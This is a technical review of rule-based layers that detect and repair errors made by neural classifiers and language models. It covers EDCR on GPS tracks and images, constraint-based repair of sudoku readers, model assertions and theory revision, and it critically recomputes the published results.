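Xi and colleagues reported very high detection scores for three base models on GeoLife, a public collection of GPS tracks. The models classified tracks as walk, bike, bus, drive or train. The first was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which detects local patterns in a track. LRCN adds layers that process the sequence over time, and LRCNa adds an attention mechanism to LRCN. The candidate conditions came from speed limits and an extra classifier for each class.

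| Base model | Error F1 | Error precision | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| LRCN | 0.875 | 0.996 | 0.780 |
| LRCNa | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.941 |

If these scores hold for new journeys, the rules find almost every mistake the CNN makes and hardly ever raise a false alarm. But it is unclear whether the scores were measured on new journeys. The researchers split the data 80/20 into non-overlapping training and test sets, which is stricter than in some earlier work, where pieces of the same journey appeared in both sets. They used the same training data for the base model and the rules. They say they measured overall accuracy on the test set, but not which set they used for the detection scores.

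The choice could make a large difference. The extra classifiers had learned from the same training data, so they may be right about nearly all of those tracks, including ones that the base model gets wrong. If so, when they conflict with the base model on the training set, the base model is almost always wrong. On new journeys the extra classifiers would make more mistakes, so a conflict would be a less reliable sign of an error by the base model.

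The accuracy results add to the doubt. The CNN was right on 75.5% of the test set and wrong on about 24.5%. If the detector really found 98.2% of those errors with a precision of 0.987, replacing each flagged label with a random choice from the other four classes would raise accuracy to roughly 81%, because about a quarter of the replacements would be right. But the full system, with learned correction rules, left accuracy at 75.5%.

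This makes the detection scores poor evidence of how well the detector works on new data. It does not prove that the scores come from the training set, because the correction rules may have relabelled very few tracks. The code is public, so another group could resolve the question by running the detector on the test set alone.

### Three detectors on images with two labels

Kricheli and colleagues compared Focused-EDR with DetRuleLearn and with a neural error predictor. The predictor had the same architecture as the base model but learned to predict whether that model would be wrong. They used their three image collections with fine and coarse labels, and counted an output as an error if either its fine or its coarse label was wrong.

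Training used 80% of the military vehicle images. For each fine class, ImageNet50 had 1,300 images for training and 50 for testing, and OpenImage36 had 2,000 for training and 400 for testing. The two rule learners chose from the same conditions.

The table gives the error F1, with *balanced accuracy* in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors that the detector flags and the share of correct outputs that it doesn't flag. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.5.

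| Images | Neural predictor | DetRuleLearn | Focused-EDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 0.802 (0.801) | 0.826 (0.835) | 0.832 (0.841) |
| ImageNet50 | 0.690 (0.729) | 0.728 (0.809) | 0.778 (0.843) |
| OpenImage36 | 0.637 (0.648) | 0.465 (0.599) | 0.658 (0.666) |

Focused-EDR scored highest on all three collections, and Kricheli and colleagues describe its lead as significant on each. On the military vehicles, however, its error F1 was only about 0.006 above DetRuleLearn's. That gap corresponds to roughly ten of the 1,621 test images, and a different split of the data could easily reverse it. Its 0.05 lead on ImageNet50 is more convincing.

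The comparison with the neural predictor is less fair because the rules could draw on a second classifier and many single-class classifiers, while the neural predictor had only the image. Some of the rules' advantage may therefore come from the additional models. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary statistical model, such as a decision tree, that received the same conditions as input, but the study did not include one.

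The PyPI download page for *PyEDCR*, the group's software, reports a run on ImageNet50 with an error precision of 0.817, an error recall of 0.743 and almost the same error F1. Together with the other scores, these figures imply that the base model made about 545 errors on 2,100 test images, and that the rules found about 405 of them and raised about 91 false alarms.

The base model in that run had a fine-label accuracy of 76.6%, whereas Kricheli and colleagues list 85.8% for the ImageNet50 base model in their accuracy results, although both are listed as the small version of DINOv2. The published detection score may therefore belong to the weaker model. High precision is easier to achieve when errors are common, so the same rules would probably score lower on the stronger model. The second classifier in the run was the large version of DINOv2, trained for two passes through the data instead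 of the base model's eight. If it is more accurate than the base model, using it directly would be simpler than building rules around the smaller one.

On OpenImage36, DetRuleLearn's error F1 was 0.465, far below the neural predictor's 0.637. According to the published accuracy figures, about 42% of the base model's fine labels were wrong, so a detector that flagged every image would have scored higher than DetRuleLearn, with an error F1 of at least 0.59. DetRuleLearn's balanced accuracy suggests that it missed too many errors. If the accuracy figures describe the same base model, its rules found only about 37% of them. The recall budget probably stopped the algorithm from adding conditions that would have caught more.

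Focused-EDR, which had no such limit, scored higher. The same calculation shows that it found between 72% and 81% of the errors but also flagged between 39% and 48% of the correct outputs. These flags could still be useful to a person who checks each one, but a layer that erased every flagged output would discard more than a third of the base model's correct answers.

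## Learning rules that correct errors

A detection rule can only remove labels. To replace them, Xi and colleagues learn one correction rule for each class. A rule for "train" might have two alternatives:

`corr_train(X) ← (pred_drive(X) ∧ cond_rail(X)) ∨ (pred_bus(X) ∧ cond_rail(X))`

The rule covers tracks that follow a railway and that the base model labelled "drive" or "bus". Learning it means choosing which pairs of predicted class and condition to include.

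### What relabelling does to the receiving class

The counts for GPS tracks in these examples are again invented. Suppose the base model labels 100 tracks "train", 65 of them correctly, and the data contain 110 real train journeys. Precision is 0.65 and recall is 65/110, or 0.591. If a correction rule adds 12 tracks to the class and 10 of them are train journeys, precision rises to 75/112, or 0.670, and recall to 75/110, or 0.682.

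The recall of the receiving class cannot fall, because the class gains labels and loses none. The class's precision rises only if the rule's confidence c, here 10/12, is higher than its previous precision P. With N existing labels and B relabelled tracks, the gain in precision is B / (N + B) × (c − P).

Xi and colleagues claim in their Theorem 3 that precision and recall both increase if and only if the rule's confidence increases. That is true when the number of relabelled tracks is fixed, but not in general. If the rule for "train" takes in another 20 tracks, 15 of them trains, its confidence falls from 0.833 to 0.781, but precision rises further, to 0.682, and recall rises to 0.818. The published proof covers only additions that are all correct or all incorrect, not mixed cases like this one. The error matters because the learning algorithm uses confidence as its objective.

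### CorrRuleLearn step by step

The algorithm, *CorrRuleLearn*, starts from a pool of pairs. For "train", the pool might contain these three:

| Base model's label | Condition | Tracks | Really trains | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drive | Follows a railway | 12 | 10 | 0.833 |
| bus | Follows a railway | 20 | 15 | 0.750 |
| drive | Pauses at several bus stops | 30 | 2 | 0.067 |

1. The algorithm discards every pair whose confidence is no higher than the current precision of "train", 0.65. The bus-stop pair goes, and the algorithm sorts the other two from highest to lowest confidence.
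2. It sets up a growing set, which starts empty, and a shrinking set, which starts with both remaining pairs. For each pair, it compares the change in confidence from adding the pair to the growing set with the change from removing it from the shrinking set, and does whichever is better.
3. Adding the "drive" pair takes the growing set from 0 to 0.833, while removing it would take the shrinking set from 0.781 to 0.750. The algorithm adds it.
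4. Adding the "bus" pair would lower the growing set from 0.833 to 0.781, while removing it raises the shrinking set from 0.781 to 0.833. The algorithm removes it.
5. If the finished rule's confidence were no higher than 0.65, the algorithm would return no rule at all. Here it returns a rule with one pair.

The rejected pair would have raised both precision and recall, as calculated above. An algorithm that maximises confidence tends to return short rules that relabel few samples. (The published pseudocode copies the pool before discarding the weak pairs. If the shrinking set keeps the bus-stop pair, step 4 comes out the other way and the better rule wins, more or less by accident.)

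The procedure comes from a general method for maximising submodular functions. An early version of the paper included a guarantee that the rule's confidence would be at least about a third of the best possible, but this relied on confidence being submodular, which it is not. For example, adding a pair that is right for 7 of 10 tracks to a rule that is right for 9 of 10 lowers confidence by 0.10. Adding the same pair to a larger rule, which also contains a pair that is right for 6 of 10, lowers confidence by less than 0.02. If confidence were submodular, the pair would lower the smaller rule's confidence by no more than the larger rule's. The later version calls the method a heuristic.

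### Why only flagged samples get new labels

Relabelling can improve results for one class and worsen them for another. In the earlier example, the condition "the speed never exceeds 40 km/h" held for 42 "drive" labels, 14 of them correct. Suppose 25 of the 42 tracks were really bike journeys. If the precision of "bike" is 0.55, CorrRuleLearn could accept the pair of this condition and "bike", because 25/42 is 0.595, which is higher. The rule would then relabel 14 real car journeys as "bike" and lower the recall of "drive" by 0.078, which exceeds the budget of 0.05.

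The combined algorithm, *DetCorrRuleLearn*, prevents this by learning the detection rules first. It runs DetRuleLearn for every class, then pairs each chosen condition with the class whose detection rule contains it. These pairs form the pool for all the correction rules. The speed condition did not fit the recall budget for "drive", so the pool does not include it as a "drive" pair.

As a result, every track that a correction rule can relabel has already lost its label. The detection rule for "drive" erased 9 correct labels, the most its budget allowed, and correction rules cannot remove any more correct labels. This protection holds only for the data used to learn the rules, and it covers recall but not precision. This approach also restricts the pool to conditions that are good at detecting wrong labels, which may reveal little about the right ones.

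*Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of the choice to people. Its method produces a comprehensive list of rules describing the groups of inputs that a model gets wrong, for developers who need to control which predictions change, for example because the model is part of a larger system.

### Why correction is harder than detection

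The base model was wrong about 24 of the 30 "drive" labels that the bus-stop condition flagged, so the condition is a good detector. Suppose that 14 of the 30 tracks are really bus journeys, 6 are car journeys and 10 belong to other classes, and that the base model already labels 100 other tracks "bus", 70 of them correctly. If a correction rule relabels all 30 flagged tracks as "bus", 84 of 130 "bus" labels are right, and precision for that class falls from 0.70 to 0.646.

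Shakarian and colleagues state the general result in a 2025 theorem on the limits of reclassification. Let α be the class that the base model predicted, β the proposed new class, and c the condition. If

P(truly β | predicted α and c holds) ≤ P(truly β | predicted β)

then relabelling those samples as β cannot raise the precision of β. The reason is that the new precision is a weighted average of the two probabilities. In the example it is (100 × 0.70 + 30 × 0.467) / 130. An average cannot be higher than the larger of the two numbers, so adding a group that is right 47% of the time to one that is right 70% of the time must lower the result. The published proof reaches the same conclusion by contradiction.

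The two tasks therefore have different thresholds. A detection condition for "drive" has to be right more than 25% of the time to raise precision, while a correction to "bus" has to be right more than 70% of the time, or for at least 22 of the 30 tracks. A better base model widens this gap. If both classes had a precision of 0.95, the thresholds would be 5% for detection and 95% for correction.

However, the theorem concerns only precision. If there are 120 real bus journeys, relabelling the 30 tracks raises the recall of "bus" from 0.583 to 0.70 and its F1 from 0.636 to 0.672. It also makes 14 of the 30 labels correct, up from 6 under the base model. A user who cares mainly about overall accuracy would want this correction, but CorrRuleLearn discards it in its first step.

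Sometimes no relabelling helps. Shakarian and colleagues consider a group of samples that the base model cannot tell apart. A well-trained model gives them all the most probable class, so any other single class would be right less often. For example, if 30 tracks labelled "drive" are 12 journeys by car, 10 by bus and 8 by train, then 60% of the labels are wrong and a detector should flag them. But "drive" is still the best single guess, because changing all the labels to "bus" would leave 10 right instead of 12. Another condition could separate the buses from the trains, provided that it carries information the base model did not already use.

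### Small gains on GPS tracks

Xi and colleagues tested the full system with all five travel modes in the training data. With no overlap between training and test journeys, accuracy rose from 0.751 to 0.763 for LRCNa and from 0.747 to 0.760 for LRCN, but stayed at 0.755 for the CNN. The paper reports the gains as relative increases of 1.6% and 1.7%, which are 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points in absolute terms.

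The CNN's accuracy did not improve, even though its detector had the highest error F1 of the three, 0.984. If that score does not hold on new journeys, the detector flagged fewer errors for the correction rules to fix. If it does hold, then among 1,000 tracks the detector would have flagged about 241 of the CNN's 245 errors and only about 3 correct labels. The correction rules could then have spoiled only about 3 correct labels, so an unchanged accuracy means that they fixed about 3 errors at most.

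The rules may have had so little effect because of how CorrRuleLearn selects pairs. Each pair had to beat the existing precision of its new class, and the algorithm favours short rules, so some classes may have ended up with no correction rule. The other two models also gained little, which fits this explanation. Under the same assumption about the detection scores, the net gain was about 13 repairs from 197 detected errors for LRCN, and 12 from 234 for LRCNa.

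Results for other ways of splitting the data suggest a further explanation. According to an early version of the paper, the extra single-class classifiers used as conditions had the LRCNa design. In the sequential splits, the researchers ordered the data by traveller so that fewer people appeared in both sets. The table below shows how much the rules changed each model's accuracy, and how much more accurate LRCNa was than the CNN before any rules were applied.

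| Split | LRCNa | LRCN | CNN | LRCNa's lead over the CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, sequential | +0.012 | +0.013 | 0 | −0.004 |
| No overlap, random | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.001 | +0.005 |
| Overlapping segments, sequential | +0.011 | +0.001 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Overlapping segments, random | 0 | 0 | +0.015 | +0.120 |
| Shared data points, sequential | +0.020 | +0.009 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Shared data points, random | 0 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.068 |

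The CNN gained only where LRCNa was the better model, and it gained most where LRCNa had its largest lead. On the sequential splits, the extra classifiers may have added little to what the CNN already got right. This cannot be the whole explanation, since LRCNa also gained from classifiers that shared its design. The differences are also small, and there is only one result for each model and split. Counting how many test tracks each correction rule relabelled, and how many of the new labels were right, would show which explanation matters most.

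### Metal prices, where an error reveals the right answer

With only two classes, a rule's confidence is the same for detecting errors as for correcting them. If a condition flags 30 "no spike" labels and 24 are wrong, then 24 of the 30 days had a spike. On the GPS tracks, by contrast, the errors were spread over several classes.

Lee and colleagues studied the daily opening prices of four metals from 2020 to 2023, with between 716 and 1,039 days of data for each metal. They trained on the first 60% of the data and tested on the last 40%. They defined a spike as a price more than two standard deviations above or below the average of a 20-day window. The 32 base models were variants of recurrent networks, which process the prices in sequence, and of convolutional networks with and without attention.

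A typical rule changes the base model's "no spike" to "spike" if a particular second network predicts a spike. From 744 candidate conditions, the researchers kept the 200 with the highest F1 in training. Their algorithm then ran DetRuleLearn for "no spike" and CorrRuleLearn for "spike", and used both resulting rules to relabel days as spikes. It never changed "spike" to "no spike", so the recall of "spike" could not fall.

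These are the results for the base model with the best F1 on each metal:

| Metal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| Copper | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
| Magnesium | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Nickel | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.60 |

The gains are much larger than on the GPS tracks, and nearly all are in recall. Cobalt also illustrates the reclassification theorem. Judging from the scores, about three quarters of the added "spike" labels were right, which is below the existing precision of 0.82, so precision fell slightly. Most users would accept that loss to find 85% of the spikes instead of 65%.

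The paper's summary reports improvements of up to 6.42% in precision, 29.41% in recall and 13.24% in F1 over the best neural models, which are also relative gains. The recall and F1 figures come from the cobalt model in the table. The precision figure comes from a nickel model whose precision rose from 0.37 to 0.40. Before the rules were applied, that model had the best recall for nickel, but its precision was far below the 0.66 of the most precise nickel model. For the models with the highest precision, the rules made no difference on three of the four metals and raised precision from 0.66 to 0.68 on nickel.

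Lee and colleagues also removed groups of networks from the rule conditions to see which mattered. Removing the recurrent networks had little or no effect. For one convolutional cobalt model, removing the other convolutional networks lowered recall by 19%, and removing those with attention lowered it by 18%. Networks similar in design to the base model therefore caught spikes that it missed, even though similar models often share errors.

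The study compares the rules only with single networks. A majority vote or an average over the same 32 networks might have brought similar gains, so the results are stronger evidence for combining models than for using rules to do it. The rules do have the advantage of showing which network caused a label to change.

### Asking a language model to try again

A correction rule must specify the new label in advance, which is impossible when the output is a system of equations. In Yang and colleagues' version for language models, a triggered rule instead becomes part of a new prompt. A small model, Phi-3, translates each word problem into equations ten times, and the rules' conditions measure how complex the equations are and how much the ten attempts differ. Each condition has a prewritten description of the fault and a suggestion, such as "Reduce the number of equations in the system".

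If any rule fires, or if a solver finds that the equations have no solution, the system writes a new prompt containing the problem, the first set of equations, the descriptions and suggestions, and a fixed worked example. A stronger model, such as GPT-4o, then writes new equations, and the solver computes the answer. The limits of reclassification do not apply in the same way, because the second model adds new information and can return any answer.

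The researchers used two problem sets, DRAW-1K (1,000 algebra problems) and GSM-8K (8,500 primary-school problems), and learned the rules from a tenth of each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the share of problems sent to GPT-4o in brackets.

| Method | DRAW-1K | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 75.2 (0%) | 52.2 (0%) |
| Re-prompt if the equations have no solution | 86.1 (13%) | 69.5 (21%) |
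| Re-prompt if a rule fires or there is no solution | 85.7 (36%) | 74.4 (43%) |
| Re-prompt every time | 91.6 (100%) | 84.4 (100%) |

The figure of over 90% that Yang and colleagues report for selective re-prompting is a ratio of total accuracies. On DRAW-1K, 85.7 is 94% of 91.6. Phi-3 alone reached 75.2, so selective re-prompting achieved about 64% of the possible improvement on DRAW-1K. On GSM-8K, it achieved about 69%. Re-prompting the same number of problems at random would achieve 36% and 43%, respectively.

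Most of that advantage came from the solver's check. On DRAW-1K, the check alone was slightly more accurate than the full system and needed about a third as many queries to GPT-4o. On GSM-8K, the learned rules added 4.9 points by sending another 22% of the problems to GPT-4o. Sending the same number of randomly chosen problems would have added about 4 points.

The specific feedback helped a little. When the prompt contained only the fixed worked example, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on DRAW-1K and 1.2 on GSM-8K. When it contained only the feedback, accuracy fell more, by 3.9 and 4.1 points. When the system re-prompted every time, it was as accurate as GPT-4o answering the original problems without feedback.

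Phi-3 could also correct its own work, though not consistently better than simpler methods. On GSM-8K, its accuracy rose to 66.2%, compared with 61.7% for a majority vote among whichever of its ten answers had a solution. On DRAW-1K, it reached 78.8%, below the 81.9% from the vote.

In another run on DRAW-1K, Yang and colleagues found that 31.2% of Phi-3's flagged answers were right, and that 80.9% were right after GPT-4o's second attempt. GPT-4o corrected 75.7% of the wrong answers and changed 7.5% of the right ones to wrong ones.

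## Repairing outputs that break a known constraint

EDCR learns from labelled examples which outputs are likely to be wrong. Another kind of rule layer uses a *constraint*, a statement that holds for every correct output, such as "a T-72 is a tank" or "each row of a sudoku has nine different digits". When the base model's output contradicts a constraint, at least one label must be wrong, and the layer changes the output until it satisfies the constraint. This requires no examples of past errors, but the contradiction does not show which label is wrong, so the layer needs another way to choose which one to change.

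### Choosing the most probable consistent output

Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, let the base model's own scores decide. The model gives each label a probability, and multiplying these gives a probability for every combination of labels. The method crosses out the combinations that break a constraint and outputs the most probable one that remains:

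`output = argmax P(y | x), over all y that satisfy κ`

Here x is the input, y is a combination of labels, and κ stands for all the constraints together. "Argmax" means the y with the highest probability.

Suppose a vehicle classifier has two fine labels, "T-72" and "2S19" (a self-propelled gun), and two coarse labels, "tank" and "artillery". The constraints allow only "T-72" with "tank" and "2S19" with "artillery". The table gives invented scores for two images.

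| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 2S19, artillery | T-72, tank |
| Scores for T-72 / 2S19 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.30 |
| Scores for tank / artillery | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.95 |
| Output before repair | T-72, artillery | T-72, artillery |
| "T-72" and "tank" together | 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055 | 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 |
| "2S19" and "artillery" together | 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405 | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 |
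| Output after repair | 2S19, artillery | 2S19, artillery |

For image A, the repair uses a confident coarse label to correct a doubtful fine one. For image B, the confident coarse label is wrong, so the repair replaces the correct fine label, "T-72", with a wrong one. With two classes at each level, the repair always keeps the label with the higher score, so it works only when the model is more confident in the correct label.

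Ledaguenel and colleagues proved that the repair never changes a fully correct output, provided that the constraints are true. Such an output already satisfies the constraints, and the most probable of all label combinations is still the most probable after those that break the constraints are excluded. The repair therefore cannot lower the share of fully correct outputs, but it can lower the share of correct labels. Suppose 100 outputs each contain one right label and one wrong one, and the repair makes both labels right or both wrong. If it makes both right in only 40 outputs, the number of fully correct outputs rises from 0 to 40, but the number of correct labels falls from 100 to 80.

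Finding the best combination of labels can be slow when there are many, because the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. When the links among the labels are close to tree-shaped, the time grows in proportion to the number of labels. In experiments by Ledaguenel and colleagues, the repair added no significant delay. Because the repair doesn't change training, an engineer can change the constraints later without retraining the model.

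The researchers tested the method with networks of several sizes on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 (60,000 small images with 100 fine and 20 coarse classes) and part of ImageNet with a hierarchy of 271 classes. They counted an output as correct only if all its labels were right. The repair significantly raised the share of correct outputs on all three tasks. The gain shrank with network size but levelled off above zero.

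Some of that gain comes from comparison with a weak baseline. The unrepaired network made a separate yes-or-no decision for every label, so it could output two digits for one image, or none. For the digits, the only constraint was that each image must have exactly one label, and the repair amounted to picking the most probable digit, as an ordinary classifier does. For the two hierarchies, a comparison with a model that already picks one class per level would show how much the hierarchy itself contributes.

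### Erasing only the doubtful parts

Sudoku's constraints are so strict that a solver can often reconstruct missing cells exactly, but a solver that assumes every digit it receives is correct will fail if one is wrong. In *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested this with sudokus made of 81 images of handwritten digits, with zeros for blanks. A network that read single digits with 99.6% accuracy, followed by a solver, completed only 67.8% of the boards correctly. This is close to the chance of reading all 81 images correctly, which is about 72% (0.996^81) if errors are independent.

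Cornelio, Stuehmer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Where and When to Reason in Neuro-Symbolic Inference*, proposed a way to keep such mistakes from reaching the solver. Their system, NASR, works in three steps:

1. A neural network looks at the image of the puzzle and proposes a complete solution.
2. A second network, the *mask predictor*, marks the cells that probably break the rules, and the system erases them.
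3. A symbolic solver fills the gaps with digits that satisfy all the rules.

Both networks learn from data, while people write the rules and the solver needs no training. The mask predictor does the same job as EDCR's detection rules, but it is itself an opaque network, so a user can see which cells it erased but not why. According to Hu and colleagues, the mask predictor learns in advance from a large synthetic dataset.

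Hu and colleagues' own method, ABL-Refl, doesn't need that dataset. It adds an output layer to the network that proposes the solution, and this layer flags the cells it classifies as wrong. Training rewards the layer when erasing the flagged cells makes the board more consistent. A board scores one point for each row, column and three-by-three block without duplicates, plus ten points if the whole board is consistent. A second training term discourages flagging more than about a fifth of the cells, because erasing every cell would also remove all duplicates.

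The researchers compared several ways of choosing which cells to erase, using the same network, rules and solver for each, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Cells that the system erases | Share of the network's errors flagged | Boards completely right |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% with the lowest confidence | 82.6% | 64.3% |
| Those marked by NASR's mask predictor | 95.9% | 82.7% |
| Those flagged by ABL-Refl | 99.0% | 93.5% |

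One missed error can ruin a whole board, so flagging 95.9% of errors still leaves more than a sixth of the boards wrong. False alarms do much less harm here than in EDCR, because the solver usually restores a correct digit if the other cells determine it. Low confidence is also a poor guide to which cells are wrong, since erasing the least confident fifth did no better than using the reader and solver alone.

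ABL-Refl trains its flags together with the network, and the flags depend on the network's internal embedding, so it cannot be added to a finished model that returns only labels. NASR scored lower, but its mask predictor is a separate module that works from the first network's output, which makes NASR closer to a rule layer in the sense used here.

Selective repair is less useful when the digits are typed instead of handwritten. In Hu and colleagues' test, the solver alone completed every typed board, while ABL-Refl completed 97.4% and reduced the running time only from 0.227 to 0.217 seconds. With a much slower solver, ABL-Refl cut the time from 106 to 32 seconds. Selective repair is therefore most useful when the input is noisy or the reasoning is slow.

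Repair also corrects fewer errors when the constraints are looser. Cornelio and colleagues applied NASR to photographs in which the objects were already labeled. The task was to name the relation between two objects, and the constraints specified which types of object each relation can connect. For example, only a person or an animal can be "wearing" something. NASR corrected most of the errors that an exhaustive solver could fix, but the improvement was only 1% to 2%. Many wrong relations, such as "holding" instead of "wearing", still connect permissible types of object.

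### Model assertions

Many useful constraints are only usually true. Cars don't normally vanish from a video for a single frame, for example, but one might pass behind a lamp post. The small checking functions in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* are suited to such cases, because they only have to indicate that an error is likely. Kang and colleagues at Stanford wrote them for four applications, based on conversations with companies and research groups:

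| Application | What triggers the assertion |
|---|---|
| Traffic video | A vehicle flickers in and out of view, or three boxes overlap heavily |
| Self-driving cars | The camera and the laser scanner disagree about an object |
| Heart recordings | The diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds |
| Television news | The same face in one scene changes identity, gender or hair colour |

The limit for heart recordings comes from European cardiology guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, including shared helper functions.

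To measure precision, the researchers drew 50 random cases that had triggered each assertion and checked them by hand. Depending on the assertion, between 88% and 100% of the cases contained a real mistake by the model. These samples are small enough that an assertion with a true precision of 94% would be right all 50 times in about one of every twenty samples. The check doesn't measure recall, since nobody counted the errors that triggered no assertion. The researchers acknowledge that assertions may not fully specify correctness.

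Assertions can also propose repairs. If the same car is labelled "car" in seven frames and "truck" in three, the software suggests "car" for all ten. If a box disappears for one frame, a developer can supply a function that estimates its position from the neighbouring frames. But if seven of the ten labels were wrongly "truck", the same procedure would overwrite the three correct ones. Kang and colleagues tested these repairs as labels for further training, so their results do not show how well the repairs would work on live outputs.

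### Recovering constraints that nobody has written down

The military vehicle dataset came with a known hierarchy, but many datasets do not. Kricheli and colleagues used Focused-EDR to recover one from a model's errors, using labels at one level as conditions for errors at the other. Suppose the base model outputs "tank" and "2S19" together for 40 training images, and "tank" is wrong for 30 of them and "2S19" is wrong for the other 10. The algorithm will probably add "2S19" to the conditions for errors in "tank". A person can then read the rule as a constraint that nothing is both a tank and a 2S19.

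Only a quarter of the "2S19" labels in these clashes are wrong, so the rule for "2S19" may leave out "tank", although the logical constraint is the same in both directions. Because Focused-EDR adds only conditions that catch new errors, it can also miss a true constraint if the base model never breaks it, or if conditions from other models have already caught the same mistakes.

To test how well constraints could be recovered from incomplete data, Kricheli and colleagues removed the labels of some fine classes from the training set. They kept the images but gave them incorrect labels from the remaining fine classes. They also removed every condition and single-class model that referred to the missing classes, then retrained the whole system from scratch. They repeated this with different shares of the fine classes removed, on all three image collections, and scored the recovered constraints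 against the true hierarchy.

Recovery and error detection both declined gradually as more classes were removed. Some decline is expected. If a picture of a T-72 now has the fine label "2S19" but keeps the coarse label "tank", the training data contain a combination that the constraint should forbid. An output of "2S19" and "tank" for that picture then counts as correct, which makes the clash seem a weaker sign of error.

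A simpler method could probably find the same hierarchy. Every training image has both a fine and a coarse label, so counting which labels occur together would show that T-72s are always tanks. Even with some wrong labels, the most common coarse label for each fine class would usually be right. The study does not include this comparison. Learning from errors has a clearer advantage when the labels don't reveal the useful constraint, for example when it involves a condition such as speed. Models retrained using the recovered constraints performed better than the originals.

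### Correcting constraints that are incomplete or wrong

A repair layer is guaranteed to leave a fully correct output unchanged only if its constraints are true. If it enforces the false rule that all birds have hollow bones, it will change every correct description of a penguin's bones, however confident the base model is.

Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Theory Revision through Predicate Invention*, developed a program called NeTheR that revises such statements with labelled data. Their running example is a task of finding photographs that Alice or Bob took of a bird or a fish, with the extra requirement that Alice's animals cannot fly. An expert writes:

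`(Alice ∨ Bob) ∧ (hollow_bones ∨ gills)`

This formula misses penguins and omits the requirement for Alice. NeTheR can delete part of the formula, add a test on a known attribute, or add a *neural concept*, a small network that learns a useful property from the pictures. In the example, it changes "Alice" to "Alice and not hollow bones" and adds a neural concept as an alternative to hollow bones and gills. With enough data, this concept might learn to recognise wings.

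Training a network for every possible position would take too long, so NeTheR first estimates the F1 each could achieve. In a small example with ten photographs, the original formula accepts three of the six it should accept and wrongly accepts two others, for an F1 of 0.55. A neural concept added next to "hollow bones or gills" could change the result for only four of the rejected photographs. If it classified all four correctly, F1 would rise to 0.86, and if it got all four wrong, F1 would fall to 0.50. NeTheR weighs the expected gain against this spread using a version of the *Sharpe ratio*, which investors use to compare returns with risk. It then trains the most promising candidate and keeps the change only if F1 improves on separate validation data.

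Bocklandt and colleagues tested NeTheR on nine datasets of images, music and time series. They generated 216 target formulas and damaged each one by removing variables until its F1 was between 0.6 and 0.9. In another 171 problems, the starting formula was a decision tree, which need not resemble the target. NeTheR raised F1 by 0.07 on average and was the only method to improve significantly on the starting formula in both experiments. Neural networks that did not use the formula often did worse than the flawed formula.

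The researchers damaged the 216 formulas only by leaving things out, so these tests are more like cases of incomplete knowledge than of false knowledge. The formulas also classified the data themselves instead of checking another model's output, so the benefit for a repair layer has not been shown. NeTheR handles only propositional logic, which cannot express general statements about relations between objects. Its repairs also make a formula harder to read, because nobody defines in advance what a neural concept means.

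### Outputs that satisfy every constraint and are still false

Even perfect constraints leave many errors uncorrected, because an output can be wrong without breaking any of them. This was true of most of the mislabelled military vehicles. Stricter constraints reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. AbdAlmageed (2026) describes AS2, a neural system that reads handwritten sudokus and builds the constraints into its choice of digits, without an external solver. On 1,000 test boards, it satisfied every constraint, but its cell accuracy was 99.89%. If that figure covers all 81 cells of each board, about 89 digits were wrong on boards that broke no rule. Two different valid boards differ in at least four cells, so at most about 22 boards contained these errors.

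A systematic mistake can satisfy the constraints on every input, so that checking them never reveals it. For example, swapping all the 3s and 8s in a finished sudoku gives another valid board. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, yet fits its training data perfectly. This can happen if the training data show only whether two digits differ, since swapping both digits leaves the answer the same. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) introduces the problem. It mainly affects models that learn from constraints instead of direct labels. ABL-Refl's flags are trained this way, since their reward depends only on consistency, although the digits also have labels in training.

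Chuprov and colleagues argue that a neural solver's answer can't be called provably correct until a symbolic check has verified that individual answer. For a sudoku, this check is quick because it only looks for duplicates. But it covers only the digits on the finished board, so if the photograph was misread, a valid solution to the wrong puzzle can still pass. Catching that error requires comparing the board with the photograph or with another source of evidence, such as a second reader trained on different handwriting.

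## When rules learned on old data hold on new data

The constraint that a T-72 is a tank holds in any city and any weather. A detection rule learned from examples is less likely to hold on new data, because it only records which conditions accompanied a base model's errors in one dataset. A distribution shift can change the errors, the conditions or both, even when it adds no new classes. For example, a rule might treat the label "drive" as an error when a GPS track pauses at several bus stops. In a city where taxis wait at bus stops, the same rule would erase many correct labels.

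### Error-detecting and distribution-invariant conditions

In 2025, Shakarian and colleagues defined what it means for a condition to survive a shift. They call a condition c *error detecting* for a particular model, class α and distribution if, in that distribution,

P(truly α | predicted α and c holds) ≤ P(truly α | predicted α)

A condition is *error detecting* for α if the model's precision for α is no higher among the α labels that the condition flags than among all the model's α labels. The two precisions can be equal, so a condition unrelated to errors also qualifies. A condition is *distribution invariant* for a set of distributions if it is error detecting in all of them.

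Invariance is a weaker property than the name suggests. A condition's confidence can fall from 80% to 30% and still meet the definition, as long as the model's overall error rate for the class is no higher than 30%. Invariance also applies only to the distributions in the set, so a condition could be invariant across ten kinds of weather and fail in an eleventh.

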